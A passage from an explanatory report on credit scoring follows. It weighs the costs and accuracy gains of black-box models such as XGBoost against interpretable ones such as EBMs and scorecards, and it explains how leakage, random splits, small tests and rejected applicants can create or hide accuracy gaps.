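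Suppose each loan is $10,000, and the lender loses 60% of a loan that defaults and earns $800 on one that is repaid. Replacing a borrower who defaults with one who repays is then worth $6,800, so 90 replacements are worth $612,000 a year. That is a significant sum, though it is less than 0.1% of the $800 million lent.

A black box also adds staff costs for validating it, monitoring it, checking that its explanations are accurate enough for adverse action notices, and answering supervisors' questions. Suppose these add $400,000 a year, roughly the cost of two or three specialists. The next table shows how many applicants a lender needs before the gain covers that cost.

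| AUC gap | Fewer defaulters per 100,000 applicants | Gain per 100,000 applicants | Applicants needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 18 | $0.12 million | 327,000 |
| 0.01 | 90 | $0.61 million | 65,000 |
| 0.02 | 177 | $1.2 million | 33,000 |

The EBM trailed CatBoost by 0.002 on Give Me Some Credit. On these assumptions, only a lender with hundreds of thousands of applicants a year should pay for a black box to recover that gap. FinRegLab found a gap close to 0.02 for logistic regression, and even a mid-sized lender would want to recover that much. Such a lender could first try an EBM or a better scorecard, which might recover most of it without the extra cost of a black box.

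The extra cost is the least certain number in the calculation, and some of it falls on others, such as supervisors. *Machine learning in credit risk* (Alonso-Robisco and Carbó, 2022) proposes a framework for supervisors to weigh the predictive benefits of machine-learning models against the cost of evaluating them. A bank that already runs boosted models for marketing or fraud would pay less than $400,000 because it has the staff and software. A small lender that had to hire its first specialist might find even a gap of 0.01 too small to justify the cost.

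The normal curves are an assumption too, but FinRegLab's simulations suggest that they are reasonable. Zhao and Cochran had each model approve everyone whose predicted risk was below a limit, after reweighting the sample to resemble US borrowers in general. These are the results for the models built on credit bureau data:

| Highest risk accepted | Approved, logistic regression | Approved, XGBoost | Share of defaulters approved, logistic regression | Share of defaulters approved, XGBoost |
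|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 65.2% | 67.7% | 12.4% | 11.2% |
| 5% | 74.9% | 76.0% | 22.0% | 18.9% |
| 7% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 31.8% | 27.2% |

At the 7% limit, both models approve about 81% of applicants, but XGBoost approves 15% fewer defaulters. Normal curves with the same two AUCs predict a reduction of 13% to 14%.

At a cautious limit of 3%, a lender mostly gains customers, because XGBoost classifies more people as very safe. At higher limits, it approves about as many people as before, but fewer of them default. Zhao and Cochran point out that US lenders opened about 55 million credit card accounts at similarly cautious limits in 2023, so an increase of nearly 4% in approvals would mean about two million more accounts. This gain would come from replacing segmented logistic regression, and an EBM might deliver much of it.

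### Measures based on profit

AUC gives equal weight to every part of the ranking, but a lender earns or loses money only on the people it approves. Profit-based measures address this directly. The simplest version compares a scoring model with approving everyone:

gain per applicant = L × (share of applicants who are rejected defaulters) − M × (share who are rejected good borrowers)

If a lender loses L = $6,000 on a default and makes M = $800 on a repaid loan, it maximizes profit by rejecting anyone whose predicted risk of default is above M / (L + M) = 800 / 6,800, or 11.8%. In the worked example, this cutoff means approving about 90% of applicants instead of 80%.

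| | 80% approved | Best cut-off, about 90% approved |
|---|---|---|
| AUC 0.80 | $46 per applicant | $64 per applicant |
| AUC 0.79 | $40 per applicant | $58 per applicant |

The better model adds about $6 per applicant in either column, while moving the cut-off adds about $18. A lender that compares models carefully but chooses its cut-off by habit may therefore be putting its effort into the smaller gain. It may have good reasons to stop at 80%, such as limited funds or fear of a recession, but it should include them in the calculation.

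Bücker and colleagues list profit-based measures among the options for credit scoring, although they use AUC themselves. One they cite is the expected maximum profit, by Thomas Verbraken and co-authors. It averages the profit at the best cut-off for each of many possible loss rates, because a lender doesn't know in advance how much of a defaulted loan it will recover.

A model with a lower AUC can be more profitable. Zhao and Cochran name four conditions under which the model with the higher AUC is always more profitable: every good loan earns the same amount, every default costs the same amount, the predicted probabilities are unbiased, and the higher-AUC model ranks borrowers at least as well at every possible cut-off. Real portfolios violate these conditions. A credit card company that earns most of its money from people who carry a balance needs a model that separates good from bad borrowers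 in the middle of the credit range, where these customers are common. It might do better with a scorecard tuned for that group than with a boosted model that is more accurate mainly among the safest applicants, who pay their bills in full and so pay no interest.

### Savings in regulatory capital

A better model can also reduce the capital a bank has to hold. Under the internal ratings-based approach, supervisors let a bank calculate this requirement from its own estimates of default risk. Alonso and Carbó estimate that replacing lasso with XGBoost would cut the requirement for the Spanish bank's portfolio by 12.4% to 17%.

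Part of such a saving can come from the shape of the official formula. For each dollar lent, the capital is

LGD × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) + √R × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD]

PD is the predicted probability of default, LGD is the share of the loan lost in a default, and R measures how strongly borrowers default together. Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. The expression estimates the losses in a very bad year, one in a thousand, and subtracts the losses the bank expects anyway. With R = 0.15, the value for home mortgages, it gives these results:

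| Predicted probability of default | Capital as a share of LGD |
|---|---|
| 2% | 15.6% |
| 5% | 26.3% |
| 8% | 33.1% |

Required capital rises with default risk, but at a slowing rate. Suppose one model predicts a 5% risk for every borrower, while another correctly predicts 2% for half of them and 8% for the other half. Expected defaults are the same, but the second model's capital averages 24.3% of LGD instead of 26.3%, a saving of about 8%. A model that separates borrowers better therefore lowers the requirement even when the bank lends to the same people.

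A 17% saving in capital is worth much less than a 17% increase in profit. If a portfolio needs $100 million of capital, the bank could replace $12.4 million to $17 million of it with borrowed money. If shareholders' money costs five percentage points more than borrowed money, that saves about $0.6 million to $0.85 million a year. The saving is measured against lasso, so an additive model with curves might achieve much of it.

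Supervisors have reason to be wary of these savings, because a model that underestimates risk also reduces the capital requirement without making the bank safer. A model can rank borrowers well and still underestimate risk, as TabPFN-3 did with the default rate.

### Whether the gain lasts through a recession

These estimates assume that the gap measured in a test carries over into use. In the worked example, even if the lender could observe the outcomes of all 100,000 applicants in a year, a test on them would measure each AUC with a standard error of about 0.004. Comparing two models on the same people is more precise, but a gap of 0.002 would still be hard to confirm, so a lender could spend $400,000 a year to recover a difference that doesn't exist.

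Suppose a recession doubles the default rate to 10% and the lender still approves 80% of applicants. The same gap in AUC, 0.80 against 0.79, now corresponds to about 170 defaulters instead of 90 and is worth $1.1 million. If the black box keeps its lead, that lead is worth almost twice as much as in a good year. But if its extra accuracy came from patterns that held only in good times, such as heavily indebted people always being able to refinance, it might fall 0.01 behind the interpretable model and cost the lender $1.1 million.

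Over four ordinary years and one recession, a black-box model that keeps its lead earns the lender about $3.6 million more than an interpretable model, or $1.6 million more after extra costs. If it falls behind in the recession, it earns only $1.3 million more before the $2 million in extra costs, so the lender would have done better with the interpretable model. The result depends on the recession year, for which lenders usually have the least data.

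FinRegLab's study can't settle whether the gain lasts, because its test months fall among its training months and Zhao and Cochran deliberately avoided the pandemic. They summarize a study by Stefania Albanesi and Domonkos Vamossy that offers some evidence that the gain can last. Its machine-learning model, built on ordinary credit bureau data, predicted substantially better than a commercial credit score, including on data from the 2008 financial crisis. But that score was designed for general use, so the result doesn't show how a readable model trained on the same records, such as an EBM or a newly built scorecard, would have compared in 2008.

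## Measurement errors that create or hide a gap

The measured gap depends on the test as well as on the models. David Hand, a statistician at Imperial College London who worked on credit scoring for many years, argued in 2006 that flawed comparisons account for much of the apparent advantage of complex models. A weak test can also hide a real gap.

### Hand's argument and the replies to it

Hand's paper, *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, relies on diminishing returns. Suppose each feature has a correlation of r with the outcome and a correlation of ρ with every other feature. Together, d features explain this share of the variation in the outcome:

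d × r² / (1 + (d − 1) × ρ)

If each feature has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome (r) and 0.5 with every other feature (ρ), one feature explains 25% of the variance, three explain 37.5%, and ten explain 45.5%. Even an unlimited number would explain only 50%. Hand thought that models follow the same pattern, in which a simple rule gets most of the possible improvement and each refinement adds less.

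Hand then listed uncertainties that standard comparisons ignore and that may be larger than the remaining difference. Applicants change between training and use, the definition of default is partly arbitrary, and researchers get more out of their own method because they know it better than the others. In his example of personal loans, a decision tree beat a linear rule at first, but its advantage faded among later customers.

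The journal printed the paper with several comments, including one by Jerome Friedman, who introduced gradient boosting and welcomed Hand's realism about fashionable methods. There are still good objections to Hand's argument. Changing applicants and arbitrary labels affect simple models too, so they make a gap uncertain without making it zero. A small gap can also be worth a lot of money, as in the earlier example where 0.01 of AUC was worth $612,000 a year. Hand's public datasets were also small, which favors simple models.

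*TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) is a newer benchmark of eight industrial datasets that tests every model on cases later than its training data. On a sample of 381,000 loans with 696 features from the consumer lender Home Credit, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.867 and a linear model 0.817. The 0.05 gap is too large to dismiss as measurement error, but this is a comparison with only one interpretable model.

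### Weak baselines and unequal tuning

The Home Credit comparison may exaggerate the accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable model. It includes no scorecard or additive model. Its linear model gives each feature a single weight, and the preprocessing replaces missing values with the feature's average, so someone with a missing record looks like a typical borrower. The features also come from top entries in a public competition, where people usually build features for boosted trees. On the FICO data, binning alone brought logistic regression level with XGBoost.

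Readers can check for this error by finding the most flexible interpretable model in the results. If it is a logistic regression without bins, curves or pair terms, the reported gap measures the accuracy lost by fitting only straight lines.

Unequal tuning can push the gap either way. The first TabArena results of Erickson and colleagues include Elo ratings for each model with default settings and after a search over 200 others:

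| Model | Default settings | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| EBM | 1,202 | 1,236 |
| XGBoost | 1,229 | 1,409 |
| LightGBM | 1,206 | 1,450 |
| CatBoost | 1,432 | 1,475 |

A researcher who tuned the EBM but left LightGBM at its defaults would see roughly a tie, with the EBM expected to win 54% of comparisons. If both are tuned, LightGBM is expected to win 77%. Leaving the EBM untuned matters much less, because tuning adds only 34 points to its rating. These ratings cover all 51 datasets, most of which aren't financial, but they suggest that matching untuned XGBoost or LightGBM is weak evidence that an EBM has no accuracy gap. CatBoost is a better baseline when there is little time for tuning, since its default settings are nearly as good as its tuned ones.

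Many studies choose a model's settings by setting aside one part of the training data as a validation set and keeping whichever settings do best on it. Erickson and colleagues found that this makes every model look worse than cross-validation does, and that it favors models that already average many copies of themselves. The EBM is one of these, so a study that uses a single validation set may understate how far the EBM trails boosting.

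If a paper gives the number of settings tried for one model but lists only "default parameters" for its rival, the comparison favors the first model.

### Random splits

A random split puts loans from the same month in both the training data and the test data. Suppose a lender relaxes its rules in March, allowing an unusual mix of loan size and term, and the March loans default at 12% instead of the usual 4%. A boosted model can learn to rate loans with that mix as high risk, which makes it more accurate on the March loans in the test data. A scorecard can't combine the two features, so it learns less from the March loans. If the lender never allows that mix again, the boosted model's extra accuracy won't carry over to new loans. Random splits therefore tend to exaggerate the gap.

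Rubachev and colleagues measured the effect by building three time-based splits and three random splits of the same size for each dataset. They compared XGBoost with three neural networks, training each model from 15 random starting points. XGBoost's lead over the neural networks was smaller on the time-based splits for six of the eight datasets, and some models changed rank. Home Credit was not one of the six. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of split can change a ranking, but it doesn't show that boosting loses its lead on loan data. It also doesn't show how additive models are affected, because it didn't include any.

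On the Home Credit data, the neural networks made errors less often over time, even though the test cases looked less and less like the training data. Rubachev and colleagues explain that later cases can be easier to predict. A lender that sees a steady AUC therefore can't conclude that its applicants haven't changed.

Most public tabular datasets can't support an out-of-time test. Rubachev and colleagues reviewed 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks. After setting aside those with other faults, they found 53 in which conditions might have changed during data collection, and only 15 of these have the dates needed for a time-based split. When the TabArena team selected its datasets, 119 passed every other filter, and 51 of these suited a random split. Of the other 68, 52 had rows whose order in time mattered and 16 had rows that came in groups, such as several rows for one person.

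Rubachev and colleagues say the FICO home-equity file, German credit and Give Me Some Credit need a time-based split that nobody can make, but TabArena includes all three among its 51 datasets. The objection is reasonable, because all three record loans made over some period. Without that split, nobody can check whether the small gaps between the EBM and boosting on these files would be larger or smaller on later borrowers.

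The choice of split also affects the lead of tabular foundation models. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduced the BeyondArena benchmark, criticizes earlier benchmarks for treating nearly all data as suited to random splits. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a technical report by the model's developers, ranks the new model first on BeyondArena overall but finds that tuned and averaged ordinary neural networks still do best on the time-based, grouped and large datasets. The time-based datasets also tend to be large, so either property could be responsible. Among datasets of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best rivals on time-based tests, which suggests that size explains much of the difference. The estimate that an EBM trails the best foundation model by 0.01 to 0.02 came from random splits, and the gap could differ for a lender's future applicants.

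If a dataset has dates but a study shuffled the rows instead of splitting them by date, the accuracy gap it reports is a poor guide to the gap in real use.

### Leaks

A leak gives a model information during training or testing that it wouldn't have in real use. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields, according to *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*. Leaks often widen the accuracy gap because a flexible model can use faint or irregular clues that a simple one can't. On an Australian electricity dataset in the review by Rubachev and colleagues, models that look up similar past cases reach nearly 100% accuracy when the data is split randomly into training and test sets.

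Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) examines a 2016 study by Muchlinski and co-authors that used random forests to predict civil wars. Muchlinski's team filled in missing values for the training and test data together, with a program that uses the outcomes to generate the replacements. For 70 of the 90 variables, every value in the test data was missing, so the program had generated all of them. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected errors like this one in studies of civil war, the complex models' lead over logistic regression largely disappeared.

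*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) compares five of these mistakes on eight classification tasks with random splits. Using the whole dataset to rescale features or to fill in missing values with the median had almost no effect on average. The other three consistently inflated the scores: copying rows into both training and test data, using all the labels to choose features, and target encoding, which replaces a category with the average outcome of the people in it.

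Target encoding replaces a category with the average label of its members, which can leak a borrower's own label into the features. If a postcode has only one borrower and that borrower defaulted, the encoded value is 1, and a tree can find all such borrowers with a single split near 1. In a category of 2,000 borrowers, one person's label moves the average by at most 0.0005, so the leak is negligible.

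This kind of leak can also hide a gap. Choosing cut points on the whole dataset, which the Duke team may have done for its binned results, gives a scorecard an unfair advantage over models that don't get the same bins. The advantage should be small with five wide ranges per feature but could be large with hundreds of narrow categories.

Readers should check that the researchers ran every step that uses the outcome, including binning, feature selection and the oversampling described for fraud data, on the training data only.

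### Two answers from the FICO data

The home-equity file shows how a faulty copy of a dataset can mislead readers. In the earlier comparisons, no model classified more than about 75% of borrowers correctly, and the best AUC was 0.814. Yet *Tabular Data Generation using Binary Diffusion* (2024), a paper on making artificial tables, lists an accuracy of 81.9% for a decision tree and 83.2% for a random forest, both trained on the real data. It repeats these figures from a paper on an earlier generator. The research group behind that generator had also published a survey of neural networks for tables, with these results on 9,871 rows of the file:

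| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 72.2% | 0.790 |
| Linear model | 73.0% | 0.801 |
| Ordinary neural network | 73.2% | 0.803 |
| Neural additive model | 73.3% | 0.807 |
| Decision tree | 80.3% | 0.893 |
| Random forest | 82.1% | 0.900 |
| XGBoost | 83.5% | 0.922 |
| CatBoost | 83.6% | 0.924 |

A reader relying on this table would conclude that an additive model's AUC is 0.117 lower than CatBoost's. In TabArena, the AUCs of the EBM and CatBoost differ by 0.001 on the same file.

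The cause is unknown. Chance is an unlikely explanation because each test fold has about 1,970 borrowers, so the standard error of an accuracy near 74% is only one percentage point. The number of rows is also an unlikely explanation, since Davis and colleagues used the same 9,871 rows and their best network reached 74.75%. Tuning can't explain it either, because TabArena tried 200 settings of each of three boosting programs and none got past 0.80.

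Duplicate rows are unlikely, because a nearest-neighbor model should benefit greatly from copies of test cases in the training data, and this one scored slightly below the linear model. The experiments with artificial tables also suggest this. Trees trained on the earlier generator's artificial borrowers still classified 79% to 81% of the real test borrowers correctly, so the generator had learned a pattern connecting the features to the outcome.

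That pattern helps trees but barely helps a linear model, and other teams' boosted trees can't find it. The most likely explanation is that the group's copy of the file contained information about the outcome that FICO's original doesn't, perhaps in unusual values of one or two columns. Anyone with that copy could test this by fitting a small tree to each feature separately and checking whether any of them predicts the outcome far too well.

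The diffusion paper's own artificial data gave trees an accuracy of about 70%. Its team may have had an ordinary copy of the file, or its generator may have missed the pattern. Two other generators in the same table gave 42% and 61%, so such failures are common.

Different copies of this file are easy to find:

- *Falling Trees* (2026) uses all 10,459 rows and 23 features.
- *GLANCE* (2024) drops the empty rows, leaving 9,871, and replaces other missing values with medians.
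- *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* (2022) removes three features and every row with a missing value, leaving 8,291 rows.
- OpenML's cleaned copy merges FICO's three special codes into one "missing" value, so a borrower who was never late looks the same as one with no usable accounts.

None of these choices is known to produce an accuracy above 80%, but each could change a gap of a few thousandths.

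TabArena reports the same problem across many datasets. Benchmarks used the same name and source for data with different features and sometimes different outcomes, which made many comparisons between studies invalid. OpenML's version numbers can also mislead, because a higher number may be an unrelated upload rather than a correction. Give Me Some Credit has 150,000 rows in TabArena and 16,714 in a version that Rubachev and colleagues reviewed. Before comparing two papers, a reader should compare their row counts, feature counts and default rates, and then check whether the simplest model scores the same in both. That last check would have missed the problem in the FICO case, where the linear models agree, so the reader also has to compare the trees.

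### Tests too small to detect a gap

A small test set can hide a real gap. The usual estimate of an AUC's sampling error is a 1982 formula by James Hanley and Barbara McNeil. For an AUC of A, measured on n₁ defaulters and n₀ good borrowers, the standard error is

√{ [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀) }

where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). Q₁ is approximately the chance that two random defaulters both rank as riskier than one random good borrower. Q₂ is approximately the chance that one random defaulter ranks as riskier than two random good borrowers.

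A test fold containing one-tenth of the FICO file has 1,046 people, about 546 of them defaulters. With A = 0.80, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.16, 14.53 and 35.48, which sum to 50.18. Dividing by 546 × 500 gives 0.000184, and the square root of that, the standard error, is 0.0136. A 95% interval around the AUC runs from about 0.77 to 0.83, which is wider than nearly all the differences between models on this file.

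In Chen and colleagues' experiments on the FICO data, AUC varied from fold to fold by about 0.025, nearly twice what the formula predicts. Ten folds are too few to measure this variation precisely, but the difference is larger than chance would usually produce. The folds may have differed systematically, for example if the researchers didn't shuffle the rows first.

A test's precision depends more on the number of defaulters than on the number of loans. A test on 10,000 loans with a 2% default rate has only 200 defaulters, and its standard error is 0.019. That is larger than the standard error for the FICO fold, even though the fold has only a tenth as many people.

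Comparing two models on the same borrowers helps a great deal. Someone with a spotless file who defaults anyway lowers the AUC of both models, so the two scores tend to be too high or too low together. If each has a standard error of s and their errors have a correlation of c, the standard error of the difference is

s × √(2 − 2c)

For the FICO fold, s is 0.0136. If the two models are tested on separate groups of people, c = 0 and the standard error of the difference is 0.019, so a gap of 0.01 is about half its standard error. If they are tested on the same people and c = 0.95, the standard error falls to 0.0043, and the same gap is more than twice its standard error. An analyst can estimate this error by resampling the test borrowers, as Koklev did for monotonicity constraints.

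Even paired tests need many loans to detect the gaps discussed here. Assuming c = 0.95 and a default rate of 2%, these are the test sizes that give an 80% chance of finding a gap at the usual 5% significance level:

| True gap in AUC | Loans in the test | Defaulters among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 7,000 | 140 |
| 0.01 | 28,000 | 560 |
| 0.002 | 700,000 | 14,000 |

A test that finds no significant difference does not show that two models are equally good. Suppose a scorecard trails XGBoost by 0.002 on the FICO fold, with a standard error of 0.0043. The 95% interval runs from a lead of 0.006 for the scorecard to a lead of 0.010 for XGBoost, so the result is consistent with no gap and also with a gap worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year to a mid-sized lender. To claim equivalence, the lender should decide beforehand how large a gap it would tolerate, such as 0.005, and check that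 the whole interval lies below that.

Averaging over ten folds makes the estimate more precise, but the folds share most of their training data, so a significance test that treats the ten accuracy differences as independent will understate the uncertainty. Confidence intervals computed from the folds also don't account for later changes in the borrowers.

### Applicants the lender turned away

Lenders learn whether applicants repay only if they approve them. A model trained and tested on approved applicants has no data on the riskiest ones, and this can hide an accuracy gap. Suppose heavy card use raises the risk of default much more for people with a recent late payment, and the lender's old rules reject everyone who has one. The interaction then doesn't appear in the lender's records. A boosted model and a scorecard would tie on those records, but the tie would not show how they would compare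 if the lender started to accept such people.

The same selection can create a gap if the lender compares a new model with the scorecard that made the approvals. In the earlier example, the lender's score has an AUC of 0.80 among all applicants, and the lender approves the safest 80%. Among the approved, that score has an AUC of only about 0.71, because the defaulters who were easiest to recognize are gone. Suppose a second score is just as good among all applicants and has a correlation of 0.8 with the first, both among defaulters and among good borrowers. The second score then has an AUC of about 0.72 among the approved. It appears to lead by 0.01 only because the lender used the first score to reject applicants.

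Lenders sometimes guess how rejected applicants would have behaved, a practice called reject inference, but they can't check the assumptions behind these guesses using approved loans alone. A better remedy is to approve a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off and record whether they repay, though this costs money. Without such a sample, readers should check whether one of the compared models made the approvals, because the test is biased against that model.

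### Features and measures that hide differences

A benchmark can also hide a gap by giving every model already summarized features, such as the external risk estimate in the FICO data. Public datasets also have far fewer features than lenders' files. The typical dataset in the collections Rubachev and colleagues reviewed has 10 to 23 features, while the typical one in TabReD has 261. Before relying on a small gap from a benchmark, a lender should check whether its own model would start from a purchased score or from the raw credit file.

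The choice of measure can also hide a gap. When default is rare, a model that ranks borrowers well and one that ranks them at random may have the same accuracy at a 50% cut-off. AUC can miss a difference among the few riskiest cases. A lender that approves 80% of its applicants can count how many defaulters each model would approve at that rate and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.
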